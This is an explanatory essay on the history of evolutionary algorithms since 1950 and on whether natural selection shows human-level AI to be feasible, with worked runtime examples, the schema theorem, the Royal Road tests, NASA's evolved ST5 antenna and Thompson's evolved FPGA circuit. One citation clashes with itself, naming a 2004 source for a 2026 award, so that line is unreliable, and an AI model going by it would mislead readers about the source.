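# Simulated evolution in machine learning: its record since 1950, and whether natural selection shows that human-level AI is feasible

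## How an evolutionary algorithm works, and what natural selection is said to prove

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that searches for good solutions to a problem by copying candidate solutions with random changes and keeping the copies that score well. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, traces the earliest work to the 1950s and notes that the field had its own journals, conferences and faculty by the mid-1990s. Engineers use these methods mainly when they can measure how good a design is but cannot derive a good one from first principles. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, credit the field with successes at scales from the molecular to the astronomical.

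Variation and selection also produced the human brain, without a programmer. Some philosophers and technologists take this as evidence that engineers can build human-level artificial intelligence, meaning machines that match people in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what evolutionary search can do, and under which conditions.

### The loop

To set up an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer chooses a representation for candidate solutions, such as a string of bits, and a fitness function, which scores each candidate. The set of candidates held at one time is the population. The procedure then runs as follows.

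1. Initialise: fill the population with random candidates.
2. Evaluate: compute the score of each one.
3. Select: keep the better-scoring candidates as parents and discard the rest.
4. Vary: copy the parents with random changes to make new candidates.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the best score is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

One round of variation and selection is a generation. Variation comes in two forms, mutation and crossover. Mutation randomly changes one candidate, for instance by flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Crossover combines parts of two candidates, so a child might take its first 40 bits from one parent and the remaining 60 from the other. Many algorithms use only mutation, which can make them much slower. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites a problem that an algorithm with both operators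 solves in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size), while a simple mutation-only algorithm needs exponential time.

Computing the scores usually takes far longer than the rest of the loop, because a score may require a long simulation or a physical test, while flipping bits takes almost no time. Researchers therefore measure the running time of these algorithms by the number of times they evaluate the fitness function.

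### One hundred bits

The smallest evolutionary algorithm has a population of one. At each step, it makes one mutated child from this parent and replaces the parent if the child scores no worse. For example, the parent might be a string of 100 bits, scored by its number of ones. The run begins with a random string, which has about 50 ones. To make a child, the algorithm flips each bit independently with probability 1/100, which averages one flip per child. By the formulas in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017), about 37% of children are exact copies of the parent, another 37% differ from it in one bit, and about 18% differ in two.

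Suppose that k zeros remain. A child improves on its parent if exactly one of those zeros flips and the other 99 bits stay the same. A particular zero flips with probability 1/100, and the other 99 bits all stay the same with probability (99/100)^99, which is slightly more than 1/e, or about 0.37 (e is the constant 2.718...). Since any of the k zeros could be the one that flips, each child improves on its parent with probability at least k/(100e).

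An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so the expected wait with k zeros left is at most 100e/k evaluations. The parent never gets worse, which means the algorithm passes through each number of zeros at most once. Even a start from the all-zeros string therefore costs, on average, no more than the sum of the waits:

100e × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100) ≈ 271.8 × 5.187 ≈ 1,410 evaluations.

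More than half of that total comes from the last ten zeros, because by then most mutations hit bits that are already correct. The bound is a little high. A sharper formula, rigorously proved by Hwang and colleagues, gives an average of about 1,070 from a random start.

There are 2^100 strings of this length, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. The evolutionary algorithm finds the best one in about a thousand tries by making random changes, without any information about what the score measures.

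### The same algorithm with a different score

Suppose the same algorithm is run with a different score, in which the all-ones string gets a 1 and every other string gets a 0. Until it reaches the target, every child ties with its parent, so the algorithm accepts every child and the string changes at random. Researchers call this the needle-in-a-haystack problem. Doerr and Kelley (2023) derive the exact expected time in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*. For 100 bits and a mutation rate of 1/100, it is about 1.58 × 2^100, or 2.0 × 10^30, evaluations.

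Blind sampling, which draws a fresh random string each time, succeeds with probability 2^−100 per try (Doerr, 2018, *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*), so it needs 2^100 tries on average. The evolutionary algorithm does somewhat worse because 37% of its children are copies of the parent, and it uses an evaluation on each copy.

Most problems of interest presumably lie between the two extremes. Doerr and Kelley also study a score that reads the string from the left and counts completed blocks of ones, giving no credit for partly filled blocks. With longer blocks, more bits must come right by luck before the score rises. The middle three rows below follow from their formulas.

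| What raises the score | Average evaluations, 100 bits |
| --- | --- |
| Any additional one | about 1,070 |
| The next one, counting from the left | about 8,600 |
| The next complete block of 10 | about 200,000 |
| The next complete block of 20 | about 48 million |
| Only the complete string | about 2 × 10^30 |

A modern computer can easily handle blocks of ten bits, and blocks of twenty are feasible if each evaluation takes little compute. In this range, each extra bit in a block multiplies the compute needed by a little under two. The search can therefore cross short stretches where its changes don't affect the score, but not long ones.

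A score can also lead the search the wrong way. If it rewards zeros instead of ones but gives the all-ones string the highest score of all, the algorithm will quickly climb to the all-zeros string. From there, only flipping all 100 bits at once improves the score, and that happens once in 10^200 tries. Trying every string in turn would be far quicker, as Hwang and colleagues point out for problems this hard.

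Counting ones, however, is about as easy as a problem can be for an evolutionary algorithm. Doerr gives a short proof of an earlier result that, for a broad class of algorithms based on mutation, no problem with a single best string takes less time on average than this one. The figure of a thousand evaluations therefore shows evolutionary search at its best, and it would be a mistake to expect it on problems whose scores give the search less guidance.

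### Fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape is the pattern of scores over all possible candidates. Each candidate is like a place on a map, where height is its score and its close neighbours are one mutation away. The geneticist Sewall Wright presented the metaphor in 1932 for combinations of genes in living populations. Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, describes it as a terrain of fitness peaks and maladaptive valleys. The landscape for counting ones is a single smooth hill, and the landscape for the needle problem is a flat plain with one spike. A candidate that beats all its near neighbours but isn't the best overall is a local optimum. Wright already worried that a large population would get stuck on one.

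In the 100-bit example, the algorithm stays the same, but changing the landscape raises the number of evaluations needed from about 10^3 to 10^30 or far more. The success of a run therefore depends largely on the landscape, which in engineering is built by a person. For example, someone might try to lower a factory's peak electricity use by evolving its production schedule. Scoring each schedule only by its maximum load states the goal correctly, but many useful changes remove one spike while another of the same height remains, so they don't improve the score. If the score also counts how often and for how long the load exceeds an acceptable level, those changes do improve it, and the search can build on them. When an evolved design turns out well, it is fair to ask how much of the solution its makers had already put into the score and the encoding.

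### What gradient descent knows that evolution does not

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which engineers train mainly by another kind of search, called gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the error, which measures how far the network's outputs on example data are from the desired ones. For each parameter there is a derivative, the rate at which the error grows as that parameter increases. At each step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the derivative from each parameter, which moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives together. It runs the network forward on some examples, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the error through the layers using the chain rule.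 A backward pass takes about as much computation as a few forward passes and yields a derivative for every parameter, however many there are.

An evolutionary algorithm uses much less information. It is a form of black-box optimisation, working from the candidates' scores alone. Evaluating a network with a million parameters gives it one number, whereas a backward pass gives a million. In the 100-bit problem, if one treats the bits as real numbers, the derivative of the score with respect to each bit is +1, so one gradient shows that every bit should increase. Mutation and selection take about a thousand evaluations to set them all to 1.

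Gradients are not always available, however. They require a score that varies smoothly with the parameters and a formula for how it varies, which an antenna on a test bench or a program that either runs or crashes does not provide. Even when gradients exist, they may not help the search. Lehre and Oliveto write the needle problem's score as the product of all the bits. At any string with two or more zeros, every derivative of that product is zero, so gradient descent would not move. Where gradients do exist, searching without them tends to take more computation as the number of parameters grows, which largely explains why neural networks came to be trained with gradient descent.

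### Existence proof or recipe

The history of simulated evolution bears on two questions. The first is what these methods have achieved, on which problems, and with how much help from the people who designed the fitness landscape. The second is whether the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence shows that engineers could feasibly run a comparable search.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate the argument that natural selection shows human-level AI to be feasible into two versions, each with its own formal premises. The first can be thought of as treating evolution as an existence proof, and the second as treating it as a recipe.

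The roboticist Hans Moravec used evolved intelligence as an existence proof when he compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible well before people managed it, and the comparison doesn't imply that aircraft designers must copy birds. A brain proves only that a physical system can be intelligent, which anyone who thinks brains work mechanically will accept. The argument needs the stronger claim that, because a blind process found intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard and human engineers will probably solve it too. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the step to human engineers rests on optimism about their abilities, which has to be supported by evidence from outside the evolutionary record. They add that someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

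The recipe version requires less human ingenuity. If variation and selection produced intelligence once, then evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers might do so again, without anybody understanding how the result works. The difficulty is instead getting enough computing power and choosing a suitable fitness function. Organisms were tested in the physical world, whereas a computer would have to simulate a realistic environment. On the other hand, natural selection did not specifically target intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it drove other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that greater intelligence often has drawbacks, including higher energy use and slower maturation, that can outweigh its benefits. An engineer who selected for intelligence directly could avoid much of this waste, though they find little basis for estimating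 how much.

Both versions also depend on whether small improvements could lead from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. There may be a smooth path of such improvements, in which case most planets with life eventually produce something like human intelligence. Or workable designs may be rare, with no such path between them, so that perhaps one living planet in 10^1000 produces it by extraordinary luck. The first possibility resembles the top row of the table above, and the second is worse than the bottom row. Evidence from Earth doesn't easily settle which is true, because in either case anyone asking the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

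## The first proposals, experiments and theories, 1950 to 1975

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and considered how to write a program that could play it well. He thought the program would need at most about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little built-in mechanism, and then educating it.

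Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection.

Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer can often see sooner which of two machines is better. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, because someone who has traced a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

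Turing also noted that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. The same limit applies to an evolutionary algorithm. He therefore wanted the teacher to also give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He saw a use for randomness in learning, since many different behaviours might satisfy the teacher and a random search could find one without keeping a record of what it had tried. But his plan depended on a designer who understands why a machine fails. He offered no evidence that random change and selection would be enough without such a designer, and he reported only modest results from the one child machine he had tried to teach.

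### Random changes to machine code

In 1958, Friedberg reported an experiment with much less guidance from a designer. He wanted a computer to improve its own program without being given a method for the task. Each program had 64 instructions and ran on a very simple simulated computer. A typical task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and store the answer in a particular place in memory.

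The procedure ran a program, checked whether the answer was right, and adjusted a running score for the individual instructions. At each location in the program, it favoured the instruction that had appeared most often in successful runs. The procedure is related to evolutionary algorithms but is not a standard example, because it selected single instructions rather than whole programs.

It solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper from the following year, reported several hundred thousand errors before the first success on one of the easiest tasks available.

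One reason is that an instruction in machine code is useful only in combination with others. Copying a bit to location 5 helps if a later instruction reads location 5, and otherwise does nothing or overwrites something important. A score for the instruction alone is therefore a poor measure of its value. Changing one instruction can also send the program down a different path, so a program that closely resembles a correct one may behave nothing like it. And since the machine judged each run only as a success or a failure, it couldn't detect a program that was nearly right. The task was close to the needle-in-a-haystack problem, where successive small changes do worse than fresh random guesses.

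In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the results. They compared machines that scored instructions with machines that didn't, and concluded that scoring could help. This is weak evidence, because even their improved machine did slightly worse than chance. The changes that helped had mostly made its steps larger, which brought the search closer to random guessing.

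The researchers had more success when they divided a problem into parts and solved the parts in order of difficulty. The arithmetic in *Some experiments in machine learning* shows why. If one simple task takes 300,000 random tries, a program that must do two such tasks, with no credit until both work, needs 300,000 × 300,000 tries, or 90 billion. If the program can solve one task and keep the solution before starting the other, it needs about 600,000. However, someone has to decide where to divide the problem, and in these experiments the researchers did.

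### Fogel's finite-state machines

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer, began evolving a different kind of program in the early 1960s. He thought intelligent behaviour required the ability to predict one's environment and choose responses based on those predictions, so he selected programs for how well they predicted. He called the method evolutionary programming.

His programs were finite-state machines, which are always in one of a limited number of internal states. When a machine reads a symbol, that symbol and the machine's current state determine which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next. To predict the sequence 010101..., a machine needs only one state, with the rule "after 0 output 1, after 1 output 0". Longer patterns need more states, because the next symbol depends on more than the one before it.

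One task in Fogel's 1966 book with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh was to predict the string 101110011101, repeated indefinitely. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel describe a later version of the experiment in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*. They began with ten observed symbols and scored each finite-state machine by the fraction of all observed symbols it predicted correctly. Each parent produced one child by random changes of five kinds: adding a state, deleting a state, changing the initial state, changing an output, or changing which state follows another. The better half of the parents and children survived, and every five generations the machines received a new symbol. With 100 machines and 750 generations, the average score of the best machine rose towards 100%.

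*Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (Fogel and Fogel, 1986) reports many variations, which give a better idea of the method's limits. None of thirty earlier runs on the same string had produced a perfect predictor. When the researchers made mutations more likely to add a state and less likely to delete one, five of ten runs did. In another set of runs, they kept children that tied with their parents and applied a small penalty for each state. One of those runs produced a perfect eight-state machine by the 63rd prediction.

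Noise made the task much harder. The researchers flipped each symbol with probability one-sixth, so even a machine that had learned the underlying pattern could get only 83% right. Their best run reached about 65% and their worst about 50%, no better than chance. The machines quickly grew to the maximum of 25 states, partly by fitting the noise.

Another sequence, 101001000..., has one more zero after each successive 1. No finite-state machine can predict it indefinitely, because that requires counting without limit. Since nearly all the later symbols are zeros, the machines in Fogel and Fogel's experiments came to score well by mostly predicting zero.

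These experiments worked better than Friedberg's partly because the score gave credit for each correct prediction. Mutation was also less disruptive. Changing one output of a finite-state machine changes its predictions only when the machine uses the corresponding transition, so a child often behaves much like its parent. Fogel and colleagues consider this resemblance crucial and say it is harder to maintain with discrete structures than with real numbers.

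Most scientists paid little attention to the work in the 1960s. Many AI researchers thought a learning machine could solve hard problems only if its designers gave it substantial abilities at the start or trained it on a graded series of easier problems. Otherwise, they thought, it would need a search on the scale of organic evolution. Fogel's results do little to answer this criticism, because a repeating string of twelve symbols is a tiny problem and the researchers made it easier by revealing the symbols gradually.

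### Evolution strategies and the one-fifth rule

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then engineering students in Berlin, began experimenting on physical objects in 1964. In an early experiment, they put a plate made of six strips, joined by five hinges, in a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 possible angles, so the plate could take 51^5, or about 345 million, shapes. The students changed the angles by small random amounts, measured the drag, and kept the new shape if the drag fell. The plate started out folded and became almost flat after a few hundred trials. A flat plate was already known to have the least drag.

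Schwefel later used the same approach on a nozzle built from interchangeable rings and arrived at an efficient shape with a series of bulges that nobody had derived from theory. In both cases a small change in shape usually caused a small change in performance. This smooth relationship came from the physics of flowing air and steam, so the experimenters didn't have to design it.

Rechenberg and Schwefel developed these experiments into a general method for real-valued parameters, the evolution strategy. In its simplest form, one parent produces one child by adding a separate random number to each parameter, and the better of the two survives. The random numbers come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the step size. If σ is tiny, about half of the children are better than their parent, but only slightly, while if σ is large, nearly every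 child overshoots.

The best compromise can be calculated for a simple landscape in which the score depends only on the distance R to the best point. Suppose there are n parameters, where n is large. Let z be a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. A mutation moves the candidate towards the best point by σz, and also sideways in all the other directions. The new squared distance is approximately

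R² − 2Rσz + nσ².

The last term is the progress lost to sideways movement. A child improves on its parent only if z is greater than nσ/(2R). The quantity nσ/R, written here as s, is the step size relative to the remaining distance, scaled by n. The probability of success is the probability that z exceeds s/2. Averaging the gains over the successful mutations gives the expected speed.

| Relative step size s | Mutations that succeed | Speed, as a share of the maximum |
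| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 48% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 71% |
| 1.22 | 27% | 100% |
| 1.68 | 20% | 93% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 17% |

R is unknown in a real search, so the ideal σ can't be computed directly. But the success rate is easy to measure, and it shows whether the steps are too short or too long. Rechenberg also analysed a landscape shaped like a narrow corridor, where progress is possible in only one direction. Half of all mutations go forward, and at the best step size a fraction 1/e of those stay inside the walls, so about 18% succeed. His rule, published in 1973, uses one-fifth as the threshold, a round number between the two results. It increases σ if more than one-fifth of recent mutations have succeeded and reduces it if fewer have.

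This keeps the step size roughly proportional to the remaining distance to the best point. In the first landscape, with 100 parameters, the search then needs about 1,200 evaluations for each tenfold reduction in that distance. With a fixed σ, it would become very slow as it approached the best point, because nearly all its steps would be too long.

The rule can also fail on a sharp ridge. It assumes that shorter steps succeed more often, which is true on a smooth slope, but on a sharp ridge the success rate may stay below one-fifth however short the steps are. The rule then keeps shrinking σ, and the search stalls before it reaches the top.

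An alternative is to let the step sizes evolve. Each candidate carries its own values of σ, which mutate and pass to its children along with the parameters. Fogel and colleagues trace this idea to Rechenberg in 1967 and credit Schwefel with a more explicit account in 1981. Fogel's group tried something similar with finite-state machines, giving each component its own inherited tendency to mutate. In 50 trials on each of two repeating strings, the machines appeared to learn at least as fast as with fixed mutation rates, though the group considered the statistical evidence preliminary.

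### Holland's genetic algorithm and the schema theorem

Evolution strategies and evolutionary programming originally relied on mutation. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, gave a much larger role to crossover, which combines candidate solutions. Others had simulated populations of artificial chromosomes before him, but his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, offered a theory of why crossover might work. The book sold only about 2,500 copies before it was reissued.

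In a basic genetic algorithm, the candidates are strings of bits. Each candidate's expected number of copies in the next generation is proportional to its score, so a string that scores 20% above average gets 1.2 copies on average. The algorithm then pairs up the copies, applies crossover to some pairs at a random cutting point, and flips a small fraction of the bits.

Holland analysed this process in terms of schemas, which are patterns that fix some positions in a string and leave the others free. If an asterisk marks a free position, `11******` matches every eight-bit string that begins with two ones. Each eight-bit string matches 2^8, or 256, schemas, so evaluating a single string gives a little information about all 256. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

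The schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings in the next generation will match a schema H:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × [f(H, t) / F(t)] × [1 − p_c × d(H) / (L − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- E[...] is the expected, or average, value, and t is the number of the current generation.
- m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match H.
- f(H, t) is the average score of those strings, and F(t) is the average score of the whole population.
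- p_c is the probability that a string undergoes crossover, and p_m is the probability that mutation flips a given bit.
- L is the length of the strings.
- d(H) is the distance between the first and last fixed positions of H, and o(H) is the number of fixed positions.

For example, suppose 20 strings in a population of 100 match `11******`, and that they score 20% above average. Let p_c be 0.7 and p_m be 0.01. Selection raises the expected number of matching strings from 20 to 24. An eight-bit string has seven possible cutting points, only one of which separates the two fixed bits, so a matching string survives crossover with probability at least 1 − 0.7/7 = 0.9. Both bits escape mutation with probability 0.99², or about 0.98. The bound is therefore 24 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 21.2 strings, so the schema is expected to spread.

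For the pattern `1******1`, with the same numbers, every cutting point separates the two ones, so the bound falls to 24 × 0.3 × 0.98, or about 7. The actual number may well be higher, since the other parent can supply the missing 1. But in general, crossover is more likely to break up patterns whose fixed bits are far apart.

Holland inferred that short schemas with above-average scores would spread through the population, and that crossover would combine them into longer and better ones. This inference, the building block hypothesis, goes well beyond the theorem, whose inequality covers only a single generation. If a schema spreads until every string matches it, its average score equals the population's and its advantage disappears, so its initial growth can't be assumed to continue. The inequality also gives no estimate of how often crossover will create a useful new combination. And it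 holds for every fitness function, including ones on which the algorithm fails, so it can't by itself explain why the algorithm succeeds on others.

### The Royal Road tests

In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland built landscapes to test the hypothesis. They argued in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that researchers had little detailed understanding of why genetic algorithms performed as they did. The simplest landscape uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earns 8 points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. Short, valuable building blocks are available from the start, and crossover can combine them. The three researchers expected the genetic algorithm to do well and simple hill-climbing to do badly.

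Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report the opposite in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations over 200 runs to find the best string. A hill-climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179. Two hill-climbers that searched more systematically never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. The successful hill-climber had no crossover and was almost the same as the one-parent algorithm in the 100-bit example.

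The main problem was hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its high score lets its copies take over the population, along with any zeros elsewhere in the string. If a neighbouring block contains three zeros, almost every string soon has zeros in the same three places. Crossover between such strings can't remove these zeros, so they remain until mutation changes them.

The hill-climber's speed is also fairly easy to explain. It takes about 301 mutations on average to complete a single block. Once some blocks are complete, mutations inside them are wasted, so the last block takes eight times as long as it would alone. Adding up the waits gives

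301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8) ≈ 6,549 evaluations,

which is close to the measured average.

Mitchell and colleagues followed up this result with an idealised genetic algorithm. It draws a fresh random string at each step, saves any new complete block, and immediately combines it with the blocks already saved. Each string tests all eight blocks at once, so their formula gives an average of about 700 evaluations, nearly nine times fewer than the hill-climber. Nobody could use the idealised algorithm on a real problem, because it must be told in advance which blocks matter. It shows how much crossover could gain under perfect conditions. The real genetic algorithm needed almost ninety times as many evaluations.

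They then changed the landscape so that the real algorithm would behave more like the ideal one. The new version had 128 bits and sixteen blocks, and each level of combined blocks raised the score only slightly. Since a string that completed a block no longer had an overwhelming advantage, its copies spread more slowly and the population stayed more varied. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and the hill-climber took about the same time to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm assembled two and then four neighbouring blocks much faster, and it reached four about twice as often. Neither assembled eight blocks within a million evaluations.

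This is a partial defence of the building block hypothesis. The authors call their results preliminary, and they adjusted both the landscape and the algorithm until crossover helped. Later work looked for other conditions under which genetic algorithms and hill-climbing perform differently. In *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, for instance, Prügel-Bennett (2004) compared them on an artificial slope interrupted by a series of hurdles. Crossover provably speeds up the search on some other problems, so the Royal Road result doesn't show that crossover is useless.

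It does show that a landscape made of building blocks isn't enough. The population also has to stay varied while the algorithm preserves the good blocks it has found, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that these requirements conflict. More mutation adds variation but destroys completed blocks, while stronger selection protects those blocks but makes hitchhiking worse.

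## Evolved programs, circuits and antennas, 1985 to the present

### Genetic programming

Friedberg's programs failed partly because a single machine instruction does little without the instructions around it. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, usually represents them as trees in which every branch is a small working program. Nichael Cramer published an early version in 1985. John Koza, a former student of Holland's, patented his own version in 1988 and made the method widely known through four books, the first in 1992.

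In a program tree, each branching point holds an operation and each end point holds an input or a constant. The formula x × x + 3 has a plus sign at the top, with x × x on one branch and 3 on the other. Since every branch returns a number, any branch can replace any other and the program will still run. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a copy of a random branch from the other. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one.

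Suppose the task is to find a formula for four data points. The score is the total error, so lower is better.

| Formula | Values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data to match | 1, 3, 7, 13 | |
| First parent: x × x + 3 | 3, 4, 7, 12 | 4 |
| Second parent: (x + 1) × 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 |
| Child: x × x + (x + 1) | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |

Here crossover replaces the 3 in the first parent with the branch x + 1 from the second, and the child fits perfectly. Each parent has five points where a branch can begin, so there are 25 ways to swap a branch of the second into the first. Only this one reduces the error, four leave it at 4, and the other twenty increase it. Genetic programming therefore needs many candidates and many generations even for small formulas.

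Harmful crossovers may also explain bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to grow without getting better. Suppose the first parent also contains a useless branch of 16 points that the program multiplies by zero. The tree now has 24 points, and two-thirds of random cuts fall inside the useless branch, where they change nothing. Such a tree is more likely to have children that score as well as it does, so useless code spreads. This slows every evaluation and means fewer changes affect what the program does. Researchers usually limit tree size or subtract a penalty for length, much as Fogel's group did with extra states.

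### Formulas from data

Symbolic regression fits a formula to data without choosing the formula's form in advance. It is probably the most widely used application of genetic programming in science. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson brought it to wide attention in 2009. They recorded the motion of oscillators and pendulums and searched for quantities that stay constant as the system moves, such as energy.

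Many formulas, however, are constant for uninteresting reasons. For a pendulum at angle θ, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by how well it predicted the way one measured variable changes with another. For example, if ω² − 2k cos θ doesn't change, where ω is the pendulum's angular speed and k is a constant, then ω must change at a rate of −k sin θ/ω as θ changes. The program can compare that rate with the recorded motion. The same calculation for sin²θ + cos²θ gives 0/0, so there is no predicted rate to compare.

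They used this score to recover known laws of motion, including an energy formula for a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. That search took about 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, and starting it from pieces of formulas for simpler systems cut the time to seven or eight hours. The program was given no laws of physics, but people had chosen the variables and operations and had decided that it should look for conserved quantities.

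Scientists now often use PySR, an open-source tool by Miles Cranmer. It evolves several populations of formulas in parallel, simplifies the formulas, and tunes their constants with a numerical optimiser that follows estimated gradients. Evolution is left to find the form of the formula, which has no gradient. PySR returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, and a scientist chooses among them. Several formulas may fit the same data and disagree outside it, so a close fit doesn't make a formula a law of nature.

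Recent work has gone beyond physics. The archive of the Humies, an annual competition for evolved results that rival human work, lists a 2023 silver award for formulas that predict clinical outcomes and a bronze for models of fluid flow around particles. According to Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, the 2026 gold went to AutoNumerics-Zero, which combines symbolic regression with evolution strategies. It looks for short sequences of arithmetic operations that approximate functions such as the exponential. The task is unusual because these functions are already known exactly, so the search can generate as much error-free data as it needs.

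### An antenna for three satellites

Genetic programming can also design physical objects if the program is a set of construction instructions. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed an antenna this way for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three satellites weighing about 25 kilograms each. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and work at two frequencies over a wide range of angles.

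Each candidate was a tree of instructions for bending wire. One instruction added a straight piece of a given length, and three others rotated the direction of construction about the x, y or z axis. In the first version, the evolved instructions described one arm, and the software copied it three times to make an antenna with four identical arms. An electromagnetic simulator then calculated how each antenna would perform.

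The score was the product of three penalties. The first measured how much of the signal the antenna reflected back. This penalty was severe until the antenna met the requirement, milder until it did slightly better than required, and then zero, so reducing reflection further did not improve the score. The second measured, at five-degree intervals, how far the antenna's gain (its signal strength in a given direction) fell short of a target. The third counted the directions in which the gain was below the acceptable minimum.

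While the first evolved antenna was going through flight tests, NASA changed the mission's orbit. The satellites now needed coverage straight along the antenna's axis as well, where the symmetry of the four arms made a dead spot unavoidable. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to manufacture precisely. They also changed the penalty for low gain, setting a target of 2 decibels and a minimum of 0 at most angles. Each decibel short of the target added 1 to the penalty, or 3 if it was below the minimum, so a gain of 1 decibel received a penalty of 1 and a gain of −1 received 5. The team then weighted the penalties by angle. Since the satellites would spin, the third part of the score now rewarded an even signal all the way round.

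The new antenna was ready within a month, met the requirements in a test chamber, and flew on 22 March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the work, reports that the team had used two evolutionary algorithms for the original requirements, which encoded and scored designs differently, and had built the best antenna from each.

A contractor had already designed a more conventional antenna, made of four wires wound into a helix. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a mock-up. Two helices achieved 38% efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months, compared with about five for the helix, and needed no circuit to coordinate its wires.

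This comparison is good evidence that evolution can be useful in engineering, though it covers only one pair of designs and comes from the team that evolved the antenna. The search also depended on engineers, who chose a wire antenna, reduced it to one arm when the four-arm design could no longer work, and rewrote the scoring function. The algorithm found how to bend the wire, which is hard to work out by hand because every segment affects the signal from the others.

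### A circuit that depended on its chip

The antenna team relied on a simulator, but Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

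A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock or external timing components. Each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasted a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second, so many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm kept a population of 50. In each generation it preserved the best string and made the other 49 using selection, crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a circuit, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and compared the average output voltages. At the start, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. Thompson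 stopped at about 5,000 generations. At five seconds per test, the roughly 250,000 evaluations took two to three weeks.

Thompson had to design the score carefully. Earlier experiments failed when the score checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0. Using the average voltage rewarded slight differences between the responses to the two tones, which later mutations could enlarge.

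Thompson fixed cells at constant values, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design digital circuits so that such effects don't matter, but the scoring did not rule them out.

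As a result, the circuit worked only in conditions close to those of the experiment. It was reliable over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved but made errors when the chip was warmer or colder. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Later attempts to reproduce it in simulation and with separate components failed, and the researchers who studied it never fully worked out how it measured time.

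Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that it could score well only by working on all of them. He expected this to help but wasn't certain it would work.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

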